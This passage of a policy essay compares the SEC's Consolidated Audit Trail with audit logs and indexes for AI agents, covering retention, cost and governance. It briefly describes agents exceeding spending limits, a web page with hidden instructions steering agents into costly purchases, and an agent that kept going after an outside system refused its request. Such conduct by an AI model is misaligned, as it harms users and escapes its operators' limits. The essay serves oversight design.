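| Travel company hands over the task | Time; company and agent codes; limit $600; handover code | The traveller's message; the agent's reasoning; the message it sent |
| Second company receives the task | Time; company and agent codes; limit as received; same handover code | The task as received; the agent's standing instructions |
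| Second company's agent pays | Time; "moves money"; $900; code shared with the payment firm | The fares it saw; its reasons for choosing one |
| Airline issues a ticket | Time; fare; booking code | The passenger's name and passport number |

Each index entry would also include a hash of the content it refers to. The hash would reveal later changes to that content but could not restore it if it were deleted.

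When the traveller complains about the $900 charge, the investigator starts with the payment firm's authorisation number and follows the codes back through the index. What happens next depends on the two limit fields:

- If the travel company's entry shows $600 and the second company's is blank, the limit was probably lost in the handover. The investigator needs to read one message, in both companies' copies.
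- If both show $600, the second agent had the limit and exceeded it. The investigator asks the second company for its records from the fare search to the payment.
- If both show $900, the travel company's agent may have misread the request, and the investigator asks to see what the traveller wrote.

The investigator begins each of these cases without reading the traveller's medical history. The companies can disclose even less by hashing each part of a record separately, so that the airline can show the fare and withhold the passport number. They should add a long random number to each part before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry such as "$600" by guessing, as a thief could with transformed tax numbers.

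The index is also enough for urgent action. If an agent is overcharging people, the index shows which company runs it and which copy to stop, and no one has to wait ten business days for the content before acting.

### Where the split design is weak

Investigators can trace a single complaint without a central index, because they can follow the codes from one company to the next. A central index is valuable for finding problems that nobody has complained about. Suppose a web page with hidden instructions causes agents at forty companies to buy expensive tickets, three at each company. No company is likely to notice three bookings, but a search of all forty indexes for payments above the stated limit would find 120.

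The alternative is to send the same query to every company and have each company's software answer from its own index. Thieves would have no single target, but investigators would have to rely on companies to answer honestly and would need to know which ones to ask. Stock regulators have a list of brokers, but nobody has a similar list of AI agent deployers.

Even without content, the index could reveal a lot about an agent's user. If an agent contacted a cancer clinic, a life insurer and a solicitor in one afternoon, someone reading the index might guess that its user was seriously ill and putting their affairs in order. If the user's code never changed, anyone with access could follow that person for years, which is SIFMA's complaint about the CCID.

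For agents, the index could use lasting codes for companies and products but give each user a new code for every task. The deployer would hold the link to the person. Market regulators need a lasting code for each customer because the customer is often the suspect. When an agent goes wrong, the customer is often the victim, and the investigator wants to know which product or copy misbehaved. The American Securities Association's idea of relying on firms' own account codes is therefore a poor fit for share trading but could work well for agents. It would, however, slow investigations of users who deliberately spread a harmful task across several deployers.

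Some incidents would not stand out in an index. In the Medicare case, the index would have listed the agent's requests to a public statistics site under "reads information", with no sign that the agent had made the server carry out instructions. To find incidents like this, companies have to search their own content, ideally with software that reports only the suspicious passages. Once OpenAI knew which site was involved, it and other AI companies could have used the index to list every other contact with that site without opening a conversation.

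The company that holds the content may also be the one at fault. Brokers have a legal duty to keep their records and hand them over, and the SEC can punish those that don't. A deployer without such a duty could refuse to hand over its records, or say they no longer exist. Storing an encrypted copy with an outside firm would make refusal harder, but that copy would also need to be protected. For ordinary bookings, a contract between the companies is probably enough.

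Access to the content needs its own controls, and the SEC's lapses suggest what they should be. The employee who showed her son an investigation could open files on a case she wasn't working on. A system could require a case number and a second person's approval, then open only the records for that case and for a limited time. This would not stop someone from photographing the screen, but it would greatly reduce the number of records they could photograph.

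### How long to keep each part

The Medicare case gives some idea of how long content should be kept. OpenAI documented the access after about 55 days and reported it after 84, and Services Australia first asked for details after about 95.

A company that deleted content after 30 days would have had nothing left to find. With a 90-day limit, it would have found the incident, but it would have deleted the records about five days before Services Australia asked for details unless it had set them aside, as companies usually do once they know of a problem. Services Australia did not know about the incident for 84 days, so it had no reason to save its server logs. A tool provider therefore has to keep its records long enough for somebody else to discover the incident and report it.

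Keeping logs for six months would have comfortably covered all of these delays. One incident is weak evidence for a general rule, but OpenAI also took months to find or disclose two of its other critical incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

The longer a company stores conversations, the more people a theft of its records could affect. A company that handles 10,000 conversations a day holds 300,000 if it keeps them for 30 days, and 1.8 million if it keeps them for 180. Suppose 500 a day lead to a payment or a change in someone else's data. If the company keeps those for 180 days and the rest for 30, it holds 375,000, about a fifth of the 1.8 million.

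That rule would have failed in the Medicare case. It would have put the task in the 30-day group as research that only read web pages, even though the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Companies should also keep the longer record whenever an outside system refuses an agent's request and the agent carries on. This would require only one more field in the index, to record refusals.

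The index can be kept for years because it is smaller and less revealing. In 2025 the SEC allowed the CAT's operators to delete data older than five years, and in March 2026 it shortened this to three, as Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reported. Brokers must keep some of their own records for six years. Three years is too short for slow cases. Sarao was charged almost five years after the orders he placed on the day of the Flash Crash, and under a three-year rule the record of those orders would have been lost by then unless someone had already saved a copy.

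However long records are kept, somebody has to be able to stop their deletion. In August 2023 the SEC's technology staff began remotely wiping phones that had not contacted the agency's management system for 45 days, assuming they were lost or unused. The phone of Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had dropped out of contact in July but still worked normally. On 6 September he noticed that its SEC apps were gone, FedScoop reported. The wipe also deleted his text messages, and the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) attributed the loss to avoidable errors. Software that deletes an agent's logs could make a similar mistake, for example by treating a task as closed while a complaint about it is still open. It should check for open complaints and investigations before it deletes anything, and the company should test that check before relying on it.

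## What the record costs and who pays

The SEC cut the CAT's storage period from six years to three, mainly to save money. When it approved the system in 2016, it expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was almost $249 million. Randall reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, acknowledged that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

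### More events, each cheaper than expected

The 2016 plan's estimate was a little over 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion in a year of 252 trading days. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, about 611 billion a day, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release. Running it that year cost an estimated $213 million, according to CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA jointly own the system.

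| | Yearly cost of the database | Records or events | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2016 | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion | $3.82 |
| Estimate for 2024 | $213 million | 154 trillion | $1.38 |
| 2025, first budget | $249 million | | |
| 2025, budget revised in November | $188 million | | |
| 2026 budget | $156 million | | |

Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, but that mixes two years. At the 2024 rate, the twelve reports on the 1,000-share order cost less than two thousandths of a cent.

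The 2024 volume was more than ten times the forecast, while the cost was less than four times the forecast. At the cost per record implied by the forecast, that volume would have cost about $588 million. The comparison is rough, because the forecast counted "records" and the later figures count "events", and because some costs don't vary with the amount of data. Even so, it supports the SEC's explanation in the Federal Register (2026) that the overrun came largely from growth in trading activity.

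The public feed of US options prices carried about 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. One stock can have hundreds of options, each with its own price and expiry date. Suppose a stock has 500 options and ten market makers quote prices for all of them on one exchange. When the stock moves by a few cents, they may send 5,000 new quotes even if nobody trades.

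CAT LLC's cloud fees, which cover storage and computing, were about the same in 2024 as in 2022, although the number of events rose by 41%. Its filing in the Federal Register (2025) puts the fees at $136 million in 2022, $128 million in 2023 and $135 million in 2024. The fee per million events therefore fell from about $1.25 to $0.88. Cloud fees still made up $122 million of the $188 million budget for 2025, and another $54 million went to FINRA CAT for operating the system.

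### What firms spend on their own reports

Brokers and exchanges also pay to collect, format, send and correct their reports, and the SEC always expected this to cost far more than the database. In its 2010 proposal, the SEC estimated that the industry would pay a total of about $4 billion to set up the system and $2.1 billion a year afterwards. The proposal would have required reports in real time, but the 2012 rule moved the deadline to 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The SEC put off a new estimate until the exchanges and FINRA had designed the system.

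In April 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run. Part of that would replace what firms already spent on older systems such as OATS. The database accounted for $55.8 million, or about 3% of the yearly total.

The CAT's database has a published budget, but brokers' spending on reporting is spread across many firms' technology and compliance departments, and in April 2026 the SEC was still asking how much they spent. The public argument about cost has therefore centred on the database, which was expected to be the smaller part of the total cost.

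Cutting the database's budget can also raise brokers' own compliance costs, which are the larger part of the total. In 2025 CAT LLC drew up a plan to save $70 million to $90 million a year by measures that included abolishing the customer codes (CCIDs) and cutting the time for linking reports from four days to two. Brokers' groups objected that brokers would get more blue-sheet requests from regulators and have less time to correct mistakes. CAT LLC dropped both ideas, which lowered the expected saving to between $55 million and $73 million.

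### Deadlines, late reports and customer data

CAT LLC blames the cost on the rules it has to follow, particularly those that require complicated linking and allow little time for it. FINRA CAT has four hours, from 8 a.m. to noon, to check each day's reports and return errors. For an order placed on a Monday, it must give regulators the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday and the final linked version by 8 a.m. the following Tuesday.

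Short deadlines are expensive because the operator has to rent enough computing power for the busiest hours. Checking an average day's 611 billion events in those four hours would mean handling about 42 million a second, compared with about 7 million if the work were spread over 24 hours. Firms can send files early, so the real peak is lower, but a looser deadline still lets the operator use fewer computers for longer.

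Until recently the system also had to produce a provisional set of linked orders by noon on Tuesday, and a later version replaced it within days. Each provisional set took computing time to produce and space to store.

Late reports add to the work. If the second broker discovers in June that it never reported an order from April, the system may have to link part of April's data again, and everyone who funds the CAT shares the cost. In its concept release, the SEC asks whether late reporters should pay for this themselves.

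In 2025 the CAT's system for customer and account information cost about $24.5 million in operating and licence fees and another $6.5 million to $9 million in cloud fees. That was about a sixth of the CAT's revised budget, although customer records must be a tiny fraction of its data. A sensitive database also needs specialised software, secure access and people to run it, so storage prices alone are a poor guide to its cost.

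### What the savings removed

The SEC approved the first large saving in December 2024, when it let the CAT handle options market makers' quotes more simply and move some working files to cheaper storage. CAT LLC expected to save about $20 million in the first year and later raised that to about $30 million. Finadium's *US SEC estimates reducing CAT operating costs could save $20mn-$27mn* reported an estimated saving of $20 million to $27 million from further relief in September 2025. Removing customers' names, which the SEC approved in January 2026, was worth another $7 million to $9 million.

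The longest list came in March 2026. The table gives CAT LLC's estimates of the yearly saving in cloud fees.

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Delete all data older than three years, options quotes older than six months and working copies older than 15 days | $23.5–32 million |
| Do less re-processing of late records | $14–19 million |
| Simplify the handling of customer and account data, but keep the CCID | $4–6 million |
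| Close the online targeted query tool, one of several ways to search the data | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Produce provisional order codes only when a regulator asks | $2–3 million |
| Give regulators some data later | $1.5–2 million |
| Stop exchanges' reports of messages they rejected | $0.5 million |

Lower operating fees account for the remaining $7 million or so of the $55 million to $73 million total. *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (regalert.today, 2026) reports that the SEC approved the list with changes and estimated it would save $50 million to $70 million compared with the 2025 budget.

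These packages overlap, so their savings can't be added together. Several of the March changes made the September relief permanent or took it further. FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* reported that the 2026 budget of $156 million already includes nine months of the September savings.

Randall writes that the SEC's November 2026 proposal would cut yearly operating costs by more than $100 million. That figure is probably the total of the cuts already under way. The 2026 budget was already $92 million below the first 2025 budget before the March changes had taken full effect. Cutting another $100 million would leave only $56 million to run a system that collects substantially the same data.

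### What the designers could have left out

Options quotes are the best candidate for lighter requirements. Most quotes from market makers never lead to a trade, as CAT LLC pointed out when it asked for the 2024 changes, yet the original plan imposed broad requirements for processing, storing and searching them. There were far fewer quotes when the SEC approved the plan, so the requirements may have looked affordable. The designers could have kept the requirements and set a quote volume, such as twice the forecast, at which the SEC would have to review them.

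They could also have made the provisional order codes available only on request. An investigator studying last month's trading doesn't need the provisional codes, because the final ones have replaced them. A regulator responding to a crash might want them, and the 2026 rules still allow for that.

The case against re-processing late records is weaker, even though the saving is much larger. If the system never links a late record, the order's history has a gap, and firms with poor reporting will probably have more of these gaps. A compromise would be to re-process late records in occasional batches, or when an investigator needs them, and to charge the firms that sent them late.

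Keeping records for less time saves the most money, but it would have saved almost nothing at the start, when the CAT had no old data to delete. An operator can begin with a long storage period and shorten it later, but it can't recover records it has deleted. *SEC Issues Order to Reduce Operating Costs of Consolidated Audit Trail* describes a less drastic saving in the September 2025 relief, which let the operators move data older than three years to cheaper, slower storage and keep it until it was five years old. The cheaper storage would have been worth paying for in slow cases like the one against Navinder Sarao.

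### Three equal shares

From 2012 the exchanges and FINRA paid to create and run the CAT themselves, according to the CAT NMS Plan. The 2016 plan was supposed to share the cost with brokers. Exchanges and other trading venues would have paid based on their share of trading, and brokers mostly based on how many messages they produced. CAT LLC proposed, withdrew and refiled several versions of the fees over the following years.

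The SEC tried to speed up the project in May 2020 by setting four target dates. If the exchanges and FINRA missed one, they could recover less of their spending from brokers.

In September 2023 the SEC approved a different method, the Executed Share Model, which charges for completed trades. Each trade's fee has three equal parts:

- the exchange where the trade took place pays a third, or FINRA does if the trade took place off an exchange
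- the broker that executed the trade for the buyer pays a third
- the broker that executed it for the seller pays a third

More than 10 billion shares change hands on US stock markets on an average day, or about 2.5 trillion a year. If stock trades alone had to cover the 2026 budget, the fee would be roughly six thousandths of a cent per share. The fee in the example would be 4.3 cents for the 700 shares traded and nothing for the 300 cancelled. The second broker, which sent the orders to the exchanges, would probably pay 1.4 cents of it. The real fee is lower because options trades also help cover the budget.

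Completed trades are easy to count but are a poor measure of who creates the cost. At the average cost per event in 2024, a firm that sent 5 billion quotes a day would add as much as $1.7 million a year to the CAT's costs, yet it would pay only for the quotes that led to trades. Charging by message would fix this but would give market makers a reason to update their prices less often, which could leave investors with worse prices. The CAT's funding principles discourage fees that harm the quality of the market.

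### The pass-through and the court

The dispute that went to court was over the exchanges' one-third share of CAT costs. Exchanges could pass that share on to brokers by raising membership and trading fees. On a budget of $156 million, brokers would owe $104 million directly, and they would pay the full $156 million if the exchanges passed on their whole share.

Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association challenged the model, and on 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's approval of it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) gives the court's two reasons. The SEC hadn't explained why it would let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers, and it had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court didn't object to the three equal shares, which the challengers hadn't disputed.

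The judges delayed their ruling so that the SEC and the industry could adjust, and it took effect on 1 December 2025. CAT LLC had stopped sending monthly invoices a few days earlier. The exchanges and FINRA kept the system running with a reserve built up from fees under the model that the court had rejected. Citadel Securities objected to this, but the SEC held that neither the ruling nor the CAT's plan prohibited it. CAT LLC warned that nobody should assume an exchange would lend it money once the reserve ran out.

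On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved the same three-way split for two more years. The new version bars the exchanges and FINRA from creating a fee that passes their CAT costs directly to their members. CAT LLC may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028. FINRA (2026) then proposed new broker fees for May to December 2026. A separate filing by FINRA (2026) covers costs from before 2022.

The ban on passing costs through may achieve less than it appears to, because the SEC accepts that an exchange can still recover the cost of its regulatory work through its general fees if it can justify any increase. An exchange that raises a membership fee for several reasons at once could recover part of its CAT bill without identifying it. The American Securities Association and others went back to the Eleventh Circuit on 24 March, eight days after the SEC's approval. The November 2026 proposal would replace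 the industry's CAT fees with money from Congress.

### Storing what an agent read

The cost of an AI agent's log depends heavily on how the recorder handles repetition. A language model generally keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole context each time, including the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. A recorder that saves every input in full therefore stores the user's first message again at every step.

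Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and its context grows by 500 tokens at each step, reaching 100,000. Saving the full input every time stores 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, or about 10 million. Saving only the new tokens stores 100,000. When the context grows evenly, full copies of a task with n steps take up (n + 1)/2 times as much space, so the waste grows with the length of the task.

The table uses assumed round numbers rather than measurements: four bytes per token, a million such tasks a day, storage for 180 days and a price of $20 per terabyte a month.

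| Method | Tokens per task | Size per task | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input at every step | 10 million | 40 megabytes | $1.7 million |
| New text, plus a full copy every 50 steps | 350,000 | 1.4 megabytes | $60,000 |
| New text only | 100,000 | 0.4 megabytes | $17,000 |

With the cheapest method, an investigator who wants to see what the model read at step 150 has to put together the new text from every step up to that point, and one missing piece leaves every later reconstruction incomplete. Many agents shorten or summarise old text when the context gets too long. The recorder has to log these changes, or the rebuilt context will include text the model could no longer see.

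The option in the middle row deals with most of this for about 3.5% of the cost of full copies. The recorder could also store a hash of the full input at every step. At 32 bytes each, 200 hashes take 6.4 kilobytes, and an investigator can use them to check that the rebuilt text is exactly what the model received. Compression can also remove much of the repetition, so a company that already saves full copies may not need to redesign its recorder.

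If the agent uses a web browser and the recorder saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at each step, the screenshots for one task take up 100 megabytes, 250 times as much as the new text. Like options quotes in a market audit trail, screenshots can account for most of the cost. A company could keep the screenshots taken around payments, refusals and changes to outside data, and delete the rest after a few days.

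Even the wasteful method costs far less than running the agent. Storing 40 megabytes for six months costs about half a cent at the assumed price. If the model's provider charged $1 per million input tokens, the same task would cost about $10 to run, or a little over $1 with a 90% discount for repeated text. The price of storage is therefore not a strong reason for a deployer to store less of a text log, though privacy may be a good one.

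### The other costs of logging agents

At the speeds measured for the Agent Flight Recorder, recording 200 events would add less than a tenth of a second to a task. Publishing the log's hashes could cost more than storing the log. At the researchers' projected prices, publishing them for 200 events would cost about half a cent on the cheaper network and almost $14 on Ethereum itself. This expense is another reason for companies with a contract to exchange hashes directly.

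A shared index of agents' actions would also be cheap to process at first. If a million bookings a day each produced 20 index entries, there would be 7.3 billion entries a year. Processing them at the 2024 rate per event of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $10,000. But a new index couldn't match that rate, because the CAT spreads its fixed costs over trillions of events. The CAT's customer information system is a better comparison, since it held relatively little data and still cost more than $30 million a year.

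The largest expense is likely to be the companies' own work, as the SEC expected for the CAT. They would have to change their software, agree on codes with other companies and investigate records that don't match. This would be hardest for small firms. If adapting a booking system costs $20,000, a firm with 10 million bookings pays a fifth of a cent per booking, while one with 1,000 pays $20. Free recording software and a common format would probably help small firms more than a discount on storage.

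### Deployers, tool providers or taxpayers

Logs that stay in a company's own systems need no funding scheme. A deployer that pays for its own storage has a good reason not to save the same text 200 times, but also a reason to save nothing, so a contract or a law has to set a minimum for what it keeps.

Somebody would have to fund the shared parts, such as a central index or a body that settles definitions. Charging deployers for each record would encourage them to keep fewer, for example by combining ten tool calls into one vague entry. Charging for each completed purchase avoids this, but a deployer whose agent makes 5,000 searches before booking a flight would pay no more than one whose agent makes five. A fee per purchase that covers a generous number of records, with a surcharge beyond that, would limit both problems. Deployers could also pay extra for records that arrive late or don't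 match, since those create work for others.

Tool providers are a worse choice to pay for the records. The airline already keeps its bookings, but it would also have to pay for records of agents that search and never buy, and it might respond by blocking those agents. If it charged agents for searches instead, the deployers would end up paying anyway. As with the exchanges' third of the audit trail's cost, the company billed may not bear the cost, and much of it would probably reach travellers through higher prices.

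The argument for public money is that agents can harm people who never chose to use them. Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer when the agent entered its Medicare site, yet it had to investigate and deal with the vulnerability. Taxpayers already fund investigations of many other accidents and crimes. A regulator that pays for the data it demands also has a reason to drop requirements it no longer needs.

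Public funding is not fully secure, because a legislature can cut it. Better Markets urged the SEC to secure funding for the CAT before taking control of it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Public funding also doesn't always come from taxpayers. US law requires the SEC to recover its yearly funding through fees on the exchanges, which collect the money from brokers, who charge their customers.

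For AI agents, deployers could sensibly pay for their own logs and a shared index, while the public pays for investigators and their searches. If a regulator wants something beyond the agreed minimum, such as every screenshot for five years, it should pay for the extra storage from its own budget.

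## Who builds and controls the system, and why firms resisted

The SEC ordered the CAT but left others to design, own, run and pay for it. Rule 613 gave the job jointly to the exchanges and FINRA, although many of the exchanges compete for the same trades. Brokers had no vote, but they had to supply much of the data and eventually most of the money.

Earlier systems had simpler arrangements. FINRA and the options exchanges owned their audit trails, and SEC staff asked for data when they needed it. For blue sheets, an SEC rule requires brokers to answer requests, the SROs set the format, and FINRA owns the software and licenses it to the SEC. Because the CAT had to serve the SEC and every SRO, the SEC required the SROs to act together, and each owns an equal share of CAT LLC, the company behind the system.

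### Twenty-seven votes

An operating committee with one vote per SRO makes nearly all of CAT LLC's decisions. A company that owns several exchanges can therefore have several votes. The table shows the vote counts, based on the SEC's April 2026 list of 27 SROs, and what would happen if each group of exchanges had a single vote.

| Group | Votes now | With one vote per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 | 1 |
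| Nasdaq | 6 | 1 |
| New York Stock Exchange | 5 | 1 |
| MIAX | 4 | 1 |
| FINRA | 1 | 1 |
| Five independent exchanges | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 10 |

An ordinary decision needs 14 votes, so any three of the four large groups can pass one by themselves. Some decisions need two-thirds of the votes, or 18. The three largest groups have 17, one short, but all four together have 21.

FINRA has complained repeatedly that these blocs can impose costs on other SROs. It owes a third of the CAT fee on every trade made off an exchange, yet it has one vote in 27. Citadel Securities proposed giving each bloc one vote and requiring a two-thirds majority for every decision about funding. The two-thirds rule alone would achieve little, because the four blocs already have more than two-thirds of the votes. With both changes, the four blocs would need support from three of the other six members.

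Neither change would give brokers a vote. They have seats on an advisory committee, whose members can attend the operating committee's meetings and offer opinions, but the SROs can vote to meet without them. Citadel Securities told the SEC that the operating committee could ignore the advisers' recommendations and had done so. The SEC couldn't add brokers to the operating committee as voting members, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only SROs may vote on committees of this kind.

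The arrangement gave nobody a strong reason to weigh the full cost of a requirement against its value. The SEC could ask for faster linking or another search tool without paying for it from its own budget, and the exchanges could hope to recover their spending from brokers. Brokers had good reason to object to the costs, but they could do so only from outside, through comment letters, requests for exemptions and lawsuits.

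It also let the exchanges help write rules that applied to them. The SROs, some of which run trading floors, asked to leave floor speech out of the CAT permanently. The request may still be reasonable, since speech is hard to capture, but the SROs' interest in the outcome is a reason for someone else to decide.

### Twelve years from the rule to the finished system

The SEC's commissioners approved Rule 613 by three votes to two on 11 July 2012, the date given in a FINRA filing in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC's own timeline uses 18 July, the date of the published release. Of the two dissenters, Luis Aguilar thought the rule had become too weak, and Troy Paredes was not convinced that its benefits justified the cost.

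Aguilar objected largely because the final rule had replaced real-time reporting with a next-day deadline much like the one brokers already had for OATS. The change made the system cheaper and gave firms time to check their data, but it also kept regulators from using the CAT to watch a crash as it happened.

Most of the dates in this table come from the SEC timeline. It leaves out the two months between the plan's approval and the choice of a builder.

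| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The SROs write a plan | July 2012 to September 2014 | 26 months |
| The SROs replace the plan, and the SEC reviews and approves it | September 2014 to November 2016 | 26 months |
| Thesys Technologies is the builder | January 2017 to February 2019 | 25 months |
| FINRA takes over and prepares for brokers' first reports | February 2019 to June 2020 | 16 months |
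| Brokers begin reporting in phases | June 2020 to July 2024 | 49 months |

More than four of the twelve years passed before the SROs chose a builder for the system, so technical failure can't explain that part of the delay. The SEC twice extended the deadline for the first plan. The SROs also needed a second joint plan to govern how they would choose the builder, and they amended that plan several times. The SEC was slow too, taking 14 months to publish the replacement plan for comment after receiving it in February 2015.

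The SROs and the SEC put some of this time to good use, working out the exemption that let brokers report their own account codes instead of a universal customer number. But resolving disagreements that a single owner could have settled in a meeting required agreement among competitors, then a filing, public comment and an SEC order.

### Thesys and the missed deadline

In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys Technologies, a company with roots in high-frequency trading. It had experience with the technology behind MIDAS, the SEC's tool for collecting market data feeds. FINRA, which had run OATS for almost twenty years, had also bid for the contract.

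MIDAS was only partial preparation for the CAT, because it took in data feeds from a few exchanges in a known format. The CAT had to accept files from well over a thousand firms, reject bad records, link the rest, collect corrections and protect customers' personal data.

The exchanges and FINRA were due to start reporting on 15 November 2017, ten months after they chose Thesys. Shortly before the deadline they asked for more time, partly because they were worried about security. Two months earlier, the SEC had disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, refused, but the exchanges and FINRA didn't start reporting until November 2018, a year late, and the system was still incomplete.

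The SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA in February 2019. Thesys had a tight schedule, and its customer was a committee of competitors. The committee's deliberations are mostly private, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of the failure was Thesys's fault. FINRA had brokers reporting 16 months after it took over, which suggests the technical problem was solvable. But FINRA started with two years of other people's work on the specifications, so comparing the two is unfair to Thesys.

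After that, most of the delay came from the size of the job. In April 2020 the SEC divided brokers' reporting into five phases and allowed a further postponement because of the pandemic. Larger brokers began with stock orders in June and simpler options orders in July. More complicated cases followed in 2021, and customer data came last. FINRA could therefore retire OATS almost three years before the CAT was complete.

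### Liability and fees

One of two long disputes during the building of the CAT was about who would pay if thieves stole brokers' data from it. The SROs wrote a contract that limited their liability to each broker to $500 or less, and told brokers they had to sign it before they could report. Brokers objected that the law required them to send their customers' data to a system whose security they had no control over.

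SIFMA challenged the contract in 2020, and the two sides agreed that reporting could start without the limit. In December 2020 the SROs asked the SEC to let them put it back, and the SEC refused the following year. The SROs then tried to change other legal terms, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. They withdrew one version before the SEC approved another in March 2023. By then brokers had been reporting for almost three years, so although the dispute took up a lot of lawyers' time, it didn't delay the system for long.

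The brokers had the better argument about liability. The SROs ran the system and could improve its security, and a $500 limit on their liability would have given them less reason to do so. The SROs could fairly reply that they had not chosen to hold the data either, since the SEC had ordered them to, and that an exchange could hardly insure itself against a theft affecting every investor in the country.

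The dispute over fees lasted even longer. The SROs filed a fee schedule in June 2017, and the SEC struck it down the next month. The SROs withdrew another in March 2018. The SEC did not approve a working fee model until September 2023, and the SROs paid for everything in the meantime. This must have made them less willing to spend quickly, though it is hard to say how many months of delay this caused. In 2020 the SEC tried to change that incentive with its target dates and required the SROs to publish quarterly progress reports.

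### What each side wanted

By 2026 the main parties had reached a surprising amount of agreement about who should pay, but for different reasons.

SIFMA objects mainly to brokers' lack of control. Two SIFMA lawyers argue in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that brokers fund the vast majority of the system while the SEC, its main beneficiary, has no incentive to limit the cost. The claim about funding needs some qualification, since the SROs paid the whole bill for more than a decade. SIFMA also complains that regulators can download large amounts of CAT data into their own systems, and that outside experts can't assess the security because nobody discloses how it works.

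**Citadel Securities** has pressed for tighter control of spending, including independent cost reviews, and was one of the challengers in the funding case. As a large trading firm, it pays a large share of the fees, so it has an obvious interest in a cheaper system.

**The American Securities Association** went furthest in opposing the data collection itself. Legis1 reports that the association spent $160,000 on lobbying in the second and third quarters of 2026, in filings that listed the CAT among other issues. The association welcomed the proposal to put the SEC in charge, although it had long described the CAT as a tool for government surveillance.

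The exchanges wanted to stop paying for a system that had grown far beyond its forecast, but keep using it. Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX supported funding by Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for equal access to the data among SROs, because exchanges need it to police trading that spreads across several markets and would no longer own the company that holds it.

**FINRA** has the most complicated position. It owns part of the CAT, pays part of its cost and runs it through a subsidiary. It also regulates brokers and fines those that report badly to the CAT. It supported funding by Congress too, and SIFMA suggested that the SEC keep FINRA's subsidiary as the operator.

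**Investor groups** wanted the CAT to survive. In 2024 the Healthy Markets Association petitioned the SEC to end the joint plan and hire a contractor to run the CAT, possibly the FINRA subsidiary already running it. Better Markets opposed removing customers' names and worried that Congress might not provide enough money.

### Which objections held up

The critics were right about cost, although much of the overrun came from growth in trading that few of them could have predicted. They were also right that the system didn't need to hold tax numbers and birth dates, because regulators still follow customers across brokers without them. A court agreed with the challengers that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on. The SEC now wants to abolish the structure that brokers complained about.

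The decision to drop real-time reporting has also held up fairly well. The investigations that the SEC has credited to the CAT took months or years, so getting the data a day earlier would have made little difference. Regulators might still want real-time data during another crash.

Brokers' error rates are now far below the 2016 plan's limit, so fears that they couldn't report accurately enough have turned out to be mistaken. The claim that older systems were good enough was even weaker, because investigators had often failed to match records from those systems.

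Some objections mainly delayed compliance. The firms that won repeated extensions for linking combined orders had a real difficulty, but each extension also gave them reason to wait in case the requirement was dropped, as it was for some quotes and port settings. A regulator can reduce this temptation by asking for evidence of progress, such as a working test, before granting another extension.

### The November 2026 proposal

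In August 2026, Atkins told the operating committee that he had asked his staff to draft a rule ending the current arrangement (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). The SEC had received hundreds of comments on its April release, and Atkins wrote that investors and firms wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the system.

The SEC's 20 November proposal would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report directly to the SEC or to a body it designates. The SEC would own the system, and Congress would fund it. Most firms would still have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and firms would have to keep their synchronisation logs for at least three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal.

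The saving of more than $100 million a year that Randall credits to the plan almost certainly comes from earlier cuts. In April, seven months before the proposal, Atkins said in a statement (SEC, 2026) that exemptions and plan amendments over the previous year had already reduced projected yearly costs by that much.

The proposal would give the SEC a reason to ask whether each feature is worth its cost, but only for features of the central database. If the SEC were short of money, it could cut its own bill by making brokers do more of the work, which SIFMA has warned against.

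Atkins expected the change to take until late 2027, and CAT LLC cannot bill brokers under the current fee model after March 2028. If the SEC runs a few months late, or Congress delays the budget, the CAT could have neither source of money. The SEC could extend the old fees, but the American Securities Association and others are already challenging them in court.

A single owner would also remove a useful check. The SEC now needs the SROs to carry out its ideas, and they object when a requirement seems too expensive. If the SEC designs the system, pays for it and uses the data, outsiders will depend on Congress, the courts and public comment to restrain it. Atkins has promised that firms will have a say after the change. An advisory committee that included privacy experts as well as brokers would help, especially if the SEC had to publish its reasons for rejecting the committee's advice.

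### Who sets the rules for agent logs

AI companies have no equivalent of Rule 613. The closest law is the European Union's AI Act, which has three articles on logs from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants:

- Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 makes the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
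- Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, again only for logs they control.

Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs more than their contents. The logs must help people spot risks and significant changes, and monitor how the system works in use. The law lists specific items only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

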